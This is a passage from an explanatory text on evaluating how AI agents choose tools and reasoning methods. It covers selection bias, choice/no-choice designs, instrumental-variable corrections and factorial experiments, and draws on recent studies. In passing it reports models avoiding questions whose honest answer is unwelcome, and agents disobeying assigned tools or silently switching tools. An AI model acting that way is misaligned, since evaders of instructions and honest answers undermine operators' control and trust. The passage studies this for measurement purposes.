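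Randomness in the model's output also affects entropy. Most models have a temperature setting that controls how often they pick something other than the most likely next word. Erdem meant to run all four models at 0.3 but left the setting out of the requests to Claude, which therefore ran at its default of 1.0, so Erdem leaves Claude out when comparing how varied the models' attacks were. Twist and colleagues used each provider's default settings and noticed that the models with a default of 1.0 used a wider variety of Python libraries than those with a default of 0.6 or 0.7.

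### What models recommend and what they use

Twist and colleagues studied how eight models choose tools when nobody tells them which to use. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. The studied models wrote code without a harness, so they were not agents in the sense used here.

The first experiment tested which libraries, or packages of ready-made code, models choose. Twist and colleagues started with a set of Python tasks, removed those whose descriptions named a library used in the reference solution, and asked each model for three solutions to each of the remaining 525. All eight models used the same three libraries most often. One was NumPy, a library for numerical work, which appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library,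 which could have inflated this figure, but Twist and colleagues found much the same preferences when they repeated the experiment with looser wording.

The second experiment looked at which programming languages the models chose. On ordinary benchmark tasks, they used Python for about 90% to 97% of problems. Twist and colleagues then described five projects that they considered poorly suited to Python because the programs had to be fast or needed close control over the machine. One was a trading platform that had to respond with very little delay. Each of the eight models wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. Rust, a language known for speed and memory safety, did not appear once.

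Twist and colleagues measured only which languages the models chose. They didn't compare how well the projects ran in different languages, so the case against Python rests on general facts about the language. A model may also write better Python than Rust, which could make Python the sensible choice for it. To find out, an evaluator would have to have the model do the same projects in each language and compare the results.

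In the third experiment, Twist and colleagues asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model had used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The models seldom ranked Python near the top and sometimes left it out, but still wrote the code in Python. Library recommendations matched use slightly better, but the rankings by recommendation and by use agreed to a statistically significant degree in only 9 of 40 combinations.

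An evaluator who had only asked these models for their favourite language would have been wrong most of the time about which one they used. If the models had used Python because they believed it was the best language for the project, they should also have recommended it. Habit fits the results better, although a model might also think that Python is good enough for a first draft and a faster language is better for the finished program.

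### Making the model do what it picked

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out whatever they picked, because a model that only names its favourite loses nothing by answering carelessly. In the main experiment, a model saw two questions, named one on the first line of its response and then answered it. The set contained 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked and then worked out questions that would produce similar text. Each model made 900 choices between questions from different categories.

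To turn pairwise choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every question i a score β_i. The probability that a model picks question i over question j is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j + α))

where α stands for the model's pull towards one position on the page. Several models had a large α, and without this term it would have distorted the scores of the questions. The researchers then converted the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of the time.

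The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically over 600 points. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models tended to avoid making ethical judgements and recommending products. They also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. That effect was −310 points, which means a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven. This result depends on the models' own labels for the questions, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels.

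Another experiment controlled for a general preference for short answers, which affects many tests of choice. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 or 20 words. Picking the shorter version could mean that a model finds sorting tedious or just that it prefers to be brief. So the researchers also offered creative tasks, such as inventing metaphors, and compared the two kinds of task at the same output length. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

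All of these were forced-choice questions, because the model could not decline both tasks. The answers show which of two tasks a model picks, but not whether it would start either one unprompted. Similarly, if an agent must choose between a script and a web form, its choice does not show whether it would have preferred to ask a colleague for the totals.

### Taking away the favourite

An agent that picks scripts every time has a largest share of 1 and an entropy of 0, and its log doesn't show how it ranks formulas and the web form. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) ran into this problem in *CAPTA* while trying to show that a website could identify the model behind a visiting agent by making it answer multiple-choice questions, much as sites ask people to prove they are human.

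One of their questions asked the model to pick a shape for the player tokens in a board game. Four models all chose the meeple, a small wooden figure, in 20 trials out of 20. Yan and colleagues then removed the meeple and asked again:

| Model | With the meeple | Without the meeple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Meeple, 20 of 20 | Knight 19, cube 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Meeple, 20 of 20 | Thimble 20 |
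| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Meeple, 20 of 20 | Cone 19, cube 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Meeple, 20 of 20 | Car 20 |

With the full set of options, the measured divergence between any two of these models is 0. Without the meeple, it is 1 bit between Claude and Kimi and 0.95 bits between GPT and Gemini, so the models in each pair differ about as much as two models can.

A free-choice test should therefore include some runs without the agent's favourite option, especially if the buyer's workplace may not have it. The first set of runs can't replace them. If the agent chose its favourite every time, those runs don't show how it would divide its choices among the other options. Even if it chose the favourite in 20 runs out of 20, the true share could be only about 84%, and the other 16% could be distributed in any way. If the agent sometimes picked other options, an evaluator can test whether it keeps choosing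 among them in the same proportions by removing the favourite.

With ten questions, Yan and colleagues identified 25 models with a mean accuracy of 99%. They also tested seven models inside each of four widely used agents and got 99.7% accuracy with 30 answers. These preferences largely held when the harness changed, which is encouraging for evaluators who hope to measure them. But a model's choice of board-game token had no consequences, and a preference between tools may change more easily when the harness changes how well the tools work. Yan and colleagues also kept the options in a fixed order and counted any pull towards a position as part of the model's fingerprint. That is fine for recognising a model, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent prefers scripts has to separate that preference from the effect of position.

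### When mistakes look like preferences

All of these measures count every choice as intended, but agents make mistakes, and mistakes can look like a preference. The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment on people. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) re-examined earlier findings that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk.

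Experimenters often measure risk aversion with a list of choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The riskier lottery gets better from row to row, so a careful person starts with the safer one and switches at some point. The more often a person chooses the safer lottery, the more risk-averse they seem.

Andersson and colleagues explain the trouble with two people, Ann and Beth, who have identical tastes. Ann makes no mistakes, while Beth sometimes picks the wrong lottery. Suppose that there are two lists of ten rows, and that Beth slips in one row out of five:

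- On the first list Ann makes 3 safe choices. Beth can be expected to make 3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8, so she seems more cautious than Ann.
- On the second list Ann makes 7 safe choices. Beth can be expected to make 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 6.2, so she seems bolder than Ann.

Beth's mistakes pull her towards the middle of the list, and the design of the list determines whether that looks like caution or boldness. Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds of list to a large sample of the Danish population. People with lower cognitive ability seemed more risk-averse on one list and less risk-averse on the other. In an early version of the paper, the researchers also fitted a model in which people could differ in how often they made mistakes. They found no significant relation between cognitive ability and risk aversion, but people with lower ability made more mistakes.

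The same thing can happen with agents. If an agent picks at random among K options in a fraction e of runs, and otherwise follows its usual shares, the evaluator will see

(1 − e)p_i + e/K

With e = 0.3, agent A's shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. The entropy of its choices rises from 0.92 to 1.26 bits, so it seems less attached to scripts, although only its error rate has changed. A similar process could explain part of a result in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where more capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer one task to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The less capable models may have weaker preferences, or they may have equally strong ones and make more errors.

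Mistakes can also all favor the same option. Suppose an agent chooses formulas in half its runs, but in 40% of those it sends the spreadsheet tool a badly formed command and the harness falls back on a script. An evaluator who looks only at what ran will record 30% formulas and 70% scripts, and conclude that the agent prefers scripts. In fact, the agent has no preference between them but is bad at calling the spreadsheet tool. Evaluators can avoid this error by logging the option the agent called for, whether or not the call worked.

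Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, built a check for this problem into their tests of how models choose between conflicting goals. In one test, a model assigns four workers to tasks over 30 rounds. It has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay, with no guidance on how much each matters. Its score runs from 0 for putting equality first to 1 for putting revenue first. A score in the middle could be a deliberate compromise, or the model could be trying for one goal and doing it badly. So each model also gets two other scores:

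- The competency score shows how well the model does when it has only one goal, either to maximise revenue or to pay everyone equally.
- The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the model's scores over 18 versions of the test, so it is high when the model makes the same trade-off every time.

Fifteen of the 16 models had competency scores of at least 0.90, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the trade-offs most of them made. Twelve had reliability scores of at least 0.80, which is a modest result because a model whose scores were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would still have a reliability of about 0.71.

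Three of the four less reliable models, Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5, were highly competent, and their scores tended to be extreme. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so an average of 0.6, for example, would wrongly suggest that the model compromised.

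## Measuring success when the option is assigned

The log of free choices also shows how often the agent succeeds with each option. This success when chosen, s_i, can differ greatly from the success rate the agent would have if it had to use the option for every task, because the agent decides which tasks it uses the option for.

Suppose a company has 100 tasks, of which 50 suit a script and 50 do not. With a script, the agent succeeds on 90% of the suitable tasks and 30% of the others. Left to choose, it writes scripts for 45 of the suitable tasks and 5 of the others, so its success when it chooses scripts is

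s = (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 50 = 0.84

If the evaluator assigns scripts throughout, its success is

q = (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.60

The agent is equally skilled in both calculations, and only the mix of tasks differs. If q_ik is the success rate of option i on tasks of kind k, then

s_i = Σ P(k | agent picks i) q_ik

q_i = Σ P(k) q_ik

Success when chosen, s_i, and success when assigned are averages of the same success rates, but the agent's choices set the weights in s_i. The two are equal if the agent picks the option equally often for every kind of task, or if the option works equally well on all of them. Otherwise, selection bias makes s_i higher or lower than success when assigned. For example, if the agent wrote scripts for 5 of the suitable tasks and 45 of the others, its success rate would be 0.36 when it chose scripts and still 0.60 when scripts were assigned.

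The bias can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the agent uses the web form for the other 50 tasks, and the form works 60% of the time on either kind of task. The agent gets 42 tasks right with scripts and 30 with the form, for an overall success rate of 0.72. A manager who sees 0.84 for scripts and 0.60 for the form might order the agent to use scripts for everything, and the overall rate would fall to 0.60.

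An evaluator who knows which tasks suit a script can correct for this without assigning the option, by calculating separate success rates for suitable and unsuitable tasks and weighting them equally. But the rate for unsuitable tasks would come from only five runs. The agent may also choose based on something the evaluator did not record, such as how tidy the dates in the file look.

### The choice/no-choice method

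Psychologists met the same problem in studies of mental arithmetic. If someone works out 20 × 30 in their head but uses a calculator for 387 × 46, they will seem faster without the calculator than with it, because they use it for all the hard problems.

*Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) uses the choice/no-choice method. In the choice condition, people solve each problem however they like, and the experimenter records which strategy they use. In a no-choice condition, the experimenter requires the same strategy on every problem and measures speed and accuracy. Because people must use that strategy on easy and hard problems alike, their choices can't bias the estimates.

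In three experiments, Siegler and Lemaire studied how 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds choose between mental calculation, a calculator, and pencil and paper when multiplying multidigit numbers. A strategy's speed and accuracy relative to the alternatives best predicted how often people chose it for a problem. Features of the problems also influenced their choices independently. People performed better when they had a choice. All three findings held for both age groups.

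Testing the first of these findings requires a no-choice condition. If the experimenter measured each strategy's speed and accuracy only on the problems where people chose it, the measurements would be affected by the choices they were supposed to explain.

Using both conditions also shows how well people match strategies to problems. In *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices*, young and older adults estimated the answers to problems such as 43 × 78. The two groups had similar preferences among strategies, but the older adults were worse at picking the most precise strategy for each problem. An agent could have the same weakness. If the agent in the example wrote scripts for 25 tasks of each kind, its choice shares and its skill with each option would be unchanged, but its overall success would fall from 0.72 to 0.60.

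### Randomising who gets to choose

Medical researchers have a related design, the doubly randomised preference trial, which Joyce, Remler and colleagues describe in *On Measuring and Reducing Selection Bias With a Quasi-Doubly Randomized Preference Trial*. Researchers first randomly assign people to an experimental arm or a choice arm. They then randomly assign a treatment to each person in the experimental arm, while people in the choice arm pick their own. According to Healthcare Economist, the Women Take Pride study compared two such treatments for women with heart disease, group sessions and a self-directed programme.

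*What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* shows that researchers can estimate three effects from the results. For the 100 tasks, with the script as the treatment and the web form as the alternative, they are:

- The average treatment effect, which is the difference between the two over all tasks. Each gets 0.60 when assigned, so the effect is 0.
- The average effect on the treated, which covers only the tasks where the agent would choose a script. Scripts get 0.84 on these and the form gets 0.60, so the effect is +0.24.
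- The average effect on the untreated, which covers the tasks where the agent would choose the form. Here scripts get 0.36 and the form gets 0.60, so the effect is −0.24.

When the evaluator assigns scripts to all 100 tasks, the agent's success rate is 0.60. Half of these are tasks it would have scripted anyway, and its success rate on those is 0.84, so its rate on the other half must be 0.36. The agent's overall success rate is 12 percentage points higher when it chooses than when it is assigned either option for every task. An evaluator who compared only the two assigned conditions would find no difference between them and might conclude that it doesn't matter which option the agent uses.

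*Sample size and power for a stratified doubly randomized preference design* divides the results of these trials differently, into treatment, selection and preference effects. A selection effect means that people who prefer one treatment tend to do better or worse than people who prefer the other, whichever treatment they get. A preference effect means that people do better on the treatment they prefer. The paper also extends the design to populations in which preferences and these effects vary between groups. For an agent, the groups would be kinds of task.

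Joyce and colleagues used a less demanding version to study how class time affects results in an introductory economics course. They repeated a randomised experiment but let the students choose their own treatment the second time. Researchers who do this can try to adjust the second set of results for everything they think influenced the choice, then compare them with the randomised results to see how much of the bias they removed. An evaluator with many ordinary agent logs could do the same with a small set of assigned runs. If sorting the logs by file size and task type lowers the estimate for scripts from 0.84 to 0.62, and the assigned runs give 0.60, the logs may be good enough for similar tasks in future.

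An evaluator can run the same task from a fresh copy with a free choice, with a script and with the form, whereas a doctor can't restore a patient to the original condition before trying a second treatment. The evaluator should still randomize the order of the runs, so that an outage or a model update does not affect one condition more than the others.

### Four ways to assign an option

The evaluator can assign an option with an instruction, by removing the alternatives, by requiring a tool call or by preparing the first step. Each of these can change more than the option:

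| Way of assigning | In the receipts task | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt ends with "use the web form" | The wording may add a hint, or make the agent more careful or more hesitant |
| Removing the alternatives | The agent has a browser but no way to run scripts or open spreadsheets | The prompt describes fewer tools, and the agent can't check its totals or recover by another method |
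| Required tool call | A setting in the model's service forces the first action to be a call to the browser | The agent may have no chance to plan first, and has to make a call even when it needs none |
| Prepared first step | The session begins with the expenses site open at March | Part of the work is already done, and the agent may continue for the sake of consistency |

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tried versions of all four on six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Their tasks involved calculating, looking up facts and working out the results of procedures such as short programs. One set of 450 tasks required three linked steps each, and the models had tools that could do every step. The results for two of the models show how much the instruction mattered:

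| Instruction about tools | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, calls | Correct | Llama-3.3-70B, calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 2,002 | 76.1% | 1,243 | 77.8% |
| None | 1,719 | 82.1% | 985 | 62.4% |
| Expensive, use sparingly | 83 | 83.6% | 347 | 67.6% |
| Do not use | 13 | 75.9% | 385 | 36.7% |

With no instruction, the Llama model used its tools too little, since it did much better when the prompt made them mandatory. The Qwen model had no such problem, and did slightly better with 83 calls than with 1,719. The Llama model's results also show that an instruction can affect more than the number of calls. When told to use tools sparingly, the model made about as many calls as when told not to use them at all, but it got nearly twice as many tasks right. Perhaps it used the calls on different tasks, or the ban made it give up on tasks it could have done.

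An extra instruction can also stop an agent from using the assigned option. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, Llama-3.1-8B made only one call in 450 tasks, even when told that tool use was mandatory. The Llama models described their intention to call a tool but never produced a valid call. On a larger set of single-step tasks, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. An evaluator who saw only the second figure might think the model was bad at using tools, when the extra instruction had stopped it from calling them.

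When Sun and colleagues removed the tools, the six models answered an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks correctly, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. But comparing these scores with scores from runs with tools does not isolate the benefit of the tools, because a model with tools also has to read their descriptions and write its calls in a strict format. To separate the benefit from the effect of these extra demands, an evaluator can add a condition in which the agent has to use the format but the tools return nothing useful.

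Sun and colleagues also compared suggesting a first step to the model with forcing one. In one version, the researchers began the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model could continue as it liked. In the other, they began the response with the opening of a tool call or of a final answer, so the model had to continue in that format. For each task, a separate classifier decided whether to steer the model towards a tool. At the setting that most favoured direct answers, Llama-3.3-70B mostly ignored the sentence, making 2,804 tool calls on 2,250 tasks, compared with 366 after the forced opening.

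Forcing the format can also lower accuracy. At another setting, Qwen3-14B made almost the same number of calls in the two versions, but got 92.4% of the tasks right after the sentence and 87.9% after the forced opening. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a model can override a mistaken suggestion but not a forced format. Accuracy may also fall because a response that must begin with the final answer leaves no room to work it out first.

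Removing the alternatives is usually the safest of the four methods for measuring q_i, as long as the agent doesn't need them to carry out the assigned option. If removing them is impractical, the evaluator can test whether success differs between two different instructions. Instructions may be the only choice when the options are approaches rather than tools, as when Lim and colleagues steered attack agents towards particular kinds of attack.

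### When the agent does not comply

Suppose the evaluator instructs the agent to use scripts for all 100 tasks. The agent obeys on the 50 suitable tasks but on only 10 of the others, and uses the web form for the remaining 40. It gets 45 of the suitable tasks right, as well as 3 of the 10 others it does with scripts and 24 of the 40 it does with the form.

Comparing by assignment means counting every run under the option that the evaluator assigned, even if the agent used a different one. This gives a success rate of 72 out of 100, or 0.72. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It is the right figure for a company that plans to give its agents the same instruction, because those agents will probably disobey it in the same way. It overestimates the agent's skill with scripts, because 40 of the runs did not use them.

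Dropping those 40 runs and comparing by actual use gives 48 out of 60, or 0.80, which is even further from the true 0.60. The agent decided when to obey, so the remaining runs are mostly ones where scripts work well. Dropping the others brings back the selection that the assignment was meant to remove.

Counting the 40 runs as failures would give a success rate of 0.48. This is a useful lower limit, because the agent could not have done worse if it had obeyed. If all 40 would have succeeded with a script, the rate would have been 0.88. Without further assumptions, the evaluator knows only that q_i for scripts lies between 0.48 and 0.88.

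An evaluator who has recorded which tasks suit a script can do better by calculating success separately for each kind of task. The two success rates are 0.9 and 0.3, and weighting them equally recovers 0.60. This method works only if the agent's decision to obey did not depend on difficulty among tasks of the same kind. The 0.3 is also uncertain because it comes from just ten runs.

Another method needs no record of the kinds of task. Suppose the agent always complies when the evaluator assigns the form, and its success rate is 0.60. Assigning scripts instead raises the success rate by 0.12 and the use of scripts by 60 percentage points. Dividing the first increase by the second (0.12 / 0.60) gives 0.20, which is how much better scripts did than the form on the tasks where the agent complied (0.80 against 0.60). This is an instrumental-variables estimate, the same approach that *What Can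 We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* applies to preference trials. It assumes that the instruction affects success only by changing which option the agent uses. It does not cover the 40 tasks where the agent disobeyed, which is where scripts would have done worst.

The best remedy is to raise compliance before the main test and then report it for each kind of task. In this example, compliance is 100% for suitable tasks and 20% for the rest, which the overall figure of 60% would hide. Total calls are a poor measure of compliance because one run can contain many calls. After Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B not to use tools, it made 639 calls in 450 tasks, and these could have come from most of the tasks or from a minority of them. The evaluator should also log runs in which the agent refuses the task outright separately from runs in which it uses another tool without saying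 so.

### Whether assigning an option makes the test unnatural

An agent that normally picks its own tools may do worse when someone else picks them, and an evaluator could mistake that for a lack of skill. Medical researchers have a similar worry about randomised trials. Marcus, Stuart and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Randomization Versus Treatment Preference*, warn that results from people assigned to a treatment may not carry over to ordinary practice. *Selective Trials* notes that experimenters often can't observe how much effort people put into a treatment. Someone who doubts the treatment may put in less, and the trial then measures the combined effect of the treatment and the reduced effort.

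How much this matters depends on what the company plans to do. If it will require the web form anyway, assigning the form in the evaluation matches how the agent will be used, whereas letting the agent choose does not. If it will let the agent choose, it needs q_i only to predict what would happen if it changed the policy or an option became unavailable.

The evaluator can also test whether assignment itself lowers performance. The agent in the example chose scripts for 50 tasks and scored 0.84 on them. If the evaluator assigns scripts on those same tasks, the agent should again score about 0.84. If it scores 0.70, the assignment may be lowering its performance. But with one run per task in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points, so a gap of 14 could be chance. Four runs per task in each condition would halve the margin. If the agent's choice varies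 between runs of the same task, the evaluator can weight each task by how often the agent picked a script for it when free to choose.

Siegler and Lemaire found that people did better with a choice of strategy, but this does not show that being assigned a strategy itself lowers performance, because people who can choose can also match the strategy to the problem. The invented agent also does better with a choice, at 0.72 against 0.60, although in the example being told what to do does not itself lower its performance.

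### Reasoning methods chosen by the experimenter or the model

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-Solve*, compared assigned and chosen options on a large scale. The options were six ways of organising a model's work:

- answering directly
- reasoning step by step
- alternating between thinking and using tools (ReAct)
- planning first and then acting
- answering, criticising the answer and revising it
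- solving the problem by writing code (ReCode).

They assigned each method to each of four models on 761 tasks from ten benchmarks. They also had each model read a task and pick a method for itself, and compared the results on 229 of the tasks:

| Model | Always answering directly | Best single method | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 62.4% | 60.3% or 67.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 55.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
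| Qwen3-Max | 49.8% | 50.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.9% | 32.8% | 27.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report two scores for GPT-5 when it chooses for itself, 67.1% in the text and 60.3% in the detailed results. They also say in one place that it answered directly on 65% of tasks and in another that it always did. Always answering directly would score exactly 60.3%, so the paper probably mixes two sets of runs. A score of 67.1% would be the best of any selection method in the study, while 60.3% would mean that GPT-5 gained nothing by choosing.

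Only Qwen3-Max fits the paper's claim that weaker models score lower when they choose for themselves than when they answer directly. It lost 7.4 points. Qwen3-30B gained 2.6 points by choosing, though it would have scored higher using ReAct every time. With 229 tasks, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Qwen3-Max picked ReCode for 21.8% of the tasks, even though ReCode had the lowest average success of the six methods when assigned to that model. Those choices could still have been sensible, because the model solved 96% of one set of programming tasks with ReCode and only 1.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its choice shares don't show which tasks it picked ReCode for. A simple classifier, trained on the text of the other tasks and the results of the assigned runs, chose methods better than the models did. It averaged 53.1% success across the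 four models, compared with 50.3% for the best single method.

The assigned methods differed in the tools they provided as well as in how the model reasoned. The model had no tools when it answered directly or reasoned step by step, but it could search the web and run code with the other four methods. GPT-5 solved 28% of the research tasks in the GAIA benchmark when it answered directly and 72% with ReAct, but much of that gain could come from the search tool. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are comparing the methods as people normally use them.

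Some of the failures may also come from the harness. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemini-3-Flash got 82% when answering directly and 12% with ReAct. When a capable model's score drops that much, an evaluator should read the logs, because the model may have given the right answer in a form the checking program couldn't parse.

Zhou and colleagues also estimate that using the best method for each task would beat the best single method by 17.1 points on average. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts a task as solvable if any method solved it in its one run. Five methods that each succeeded at random on 30% of tasks would together solve 83% of them, but nobody could predict which method would succeed on which task.

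### Whether models call tools when they need them

Deciding whether to use a tool is also a choice between options. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) judged this choice against what each model could do alone. They had four small open models try each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. If a model failed a problem at least once, they counted it as one where that model needed the calculator. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model used it.

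The models' calls often did not match their needs, with a mismatch on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Dividing the published counts by need shows what each model was doing wrong:

| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator | Used it when needed | Used it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% |

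Qwen3-8B used the calculator more often when it needed to, but also used it for many problems it could solve alone. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator slightly less often when it needed it than when it did not, so access to the tool did little to make up for the model's weakness. These habits did not carry over to 817 factual questions with a search tool, where Qwen3-8B skipped needed searches more often than it made unnecessary ones.

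The definition of need is strict because a model counts as needing help with a problem if it fails even once in ten tries. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing the calculator was 26.2% with five tries and 34.7% with fifteen. Sun and colleagues labeled their tasks using a single try, which requires fewer runs but makes the label close to random when a model succeeds about half the time.

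Cheng and colleagues made the models work without the tool on every problem but never made them use it on every problem, so they measured whether the models needed the tool, not whether it helped. The difference matters little for a calculator, but a search may return nothing useful, or something wrong. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges a decision to search the web by the search's usefulness and cost, as well as by whether the model needed it.

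Sun's and Cheng's teams also looked inside the models for the cause of the bad choices. Both trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity before it responds, to predict whether the model would need the tool. In Sun's study, given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, a probe scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time. Both teams conclude that the models often have the information needed to decide but do not act on it.

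That is one explanation, but a probe may be detecting how hard a problem looks rather than the model's recognition of its own limits. Longer sums, for example, are harder, and their length is visible in the text. Cheng and colleagues found that their probes worked less well on the factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty. They describe this evidence as correlational.

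Before models answered each question, Cheng and colleagues asked them whether they needed a tool. The replies matched the models' actual needs poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any of the 817 factual questions. Asking also changed what the models did next, and Qwen3-8B changed its decision about using the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent chooses in ordinary use should therefore not ask it about the choice beforehand.

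Using the probes to make the decision for the models worked better. Cheng and colleagues forced a call when the probe indicated need and blocked it otherwise, which cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. They did not report whether the model got more answers right. Sun and colleagues steered their six models with the prepared sentences. On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

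## Varying several factors at once to find what moves choice and what moves success

Most of the tool-calling experiments changed one thing at a time, such as the instruction or the way the response began. In ordinary use, an agent faces several conditions at once. For example, a tool may come first or last in its list, and the prompt may or may not mention it. A factorial design tests every combination of such conditions. Each condition the evaluator varies is a factor, its possible settings are its levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. Two factors with two levels each give a 2×2 design with four cells, which Lim and colleagues used for their attack agents' prompts.

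### Four cells with two outcomes each

Suppose the receipts agent has only a spreadsheet tool and a script tool. The evaluator varies whether the spreadsheet comes first or last in the tool list, and whether the prompt names it. For each of the four combinations, the agent chooses its tool freely in some runs, is assigned the spreadsheet in others, and is assigned the script in the rest. All the tasks are alike, so whether the agent or the evaluator picks the tool doesn't affect success.

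| Spreadsheet's position | Named in the prompt | Share of choices | Success when assigned: spreadsheet | Success when assigned: script | Overall success in free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | No | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| First | No | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Last | Yes | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First | Yes | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes level. Moving the spreadsheet from last to first raises its share by 0.20 whether or not the prompt names it, so the main effect of position is 0.20. The main effect of naming is 0.04.

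Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. To measure the interaction, the evaluator takes the effect of position at one level of the other factor and subtracts it from the effect of position at the other level. Here both effects are 0.20, so the interaction is zero.

In the two unnamed cells, moving the spreadsheet to the top raises overall success from 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.49 to 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.55. In the assigned runs, the agent succeeds just as often with each tool as before, so its ability has not changed, even though it would look better on a leaderboard.

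A factor can also change ability. If the prompt named the spreadsheet and added that its filter can select a month, the success rate when the spreadsheet is assigned might rise to 0.80. Each combination of factor settings therefore needs assigned runs as well as free ones.

### What testing one factor at a time misses

An evaluator who starts with the spreadsheet last and unnamed, then changes one factor at a time, tests only three of the four cells. Their shares are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.34. Adding both changes to the starting share of 0.30 predicts 0.54 for the untested cell, which is correct in this case.

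But suppose the agent nearly always uses a tool that is both named in the prompt and at the top of the list, making the true share in the fourth cell 0.90. The other three cells would be the same. Putting the tool at the top would raise its share by 0.20 when the prompt doesn't name it and by 0.56 when it does, an interaction of 0.36. If a company's product lists the spreadsheet first and mentions it in the prompt, the evaluator's prediction would be 36 percentage points too low.

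Crossing the factors also reduces the number of runs needed. With 400 free runs divided equally among four cells, each main effect compares 200 runs with 200 others, because every run counts towards both comparisons. Three separate conditions would need 200 runs each, or 600 in total, to give comparisons of the same size.

The evaluator should run the same tasks in every cell and shuffle the order of the runs. If all the runs with the spreadsheet first took place on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, a change to the model overnight would look like an effect of position. In *BiasBusters*, a study of how models choose among equivalent tools, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepSeek's choices varied unusually between repeats of the same experiment. The provider had updated the model without notice, so one of the repeats had tested a different model, and the researchers had to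 rerun the DeepSeek experiments.

### Larger designs and the conditional logit model

With more options and more factors, a table of shares becomes hard to read. Economists often summarise such data with the conditional logit model. It gives each option i a score V_i, which adds up the contributions of its features:

V_i = a_i + b x_i + c z_i

Here x_i might be 1 if the tool's description contains praise and 0 if it does not, and z_i might be the number of steps the tool needs. The constant a_i stands for whatever else makes the agent pick the option. The probability that the agent picks option i from the available options is

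P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

The evaluator estimates the constants and coefficients by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect the choice, so the evaluator can set one option's constant to zero. The Bradley-Terry model, which *AI Revealed Preferences* used for pairs of questions, is a special case with two options.

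If a feature has a coefficient of b, adding it to an option multiplies the odds of the agent picking that option over any other by exp(b). Suppose the agent's constant is 1 for scripts and 0 for both formulas and the web form. It then picks scripts in 57.6% of runs and each of the other two in 21.2%. If praise has a coefficient of 0.85, praising the formula tool multiplies its odds against each of the others by 2.34. The shares become 44.9% for scripts, 38.6% for formulas and 16.5% for the web form.

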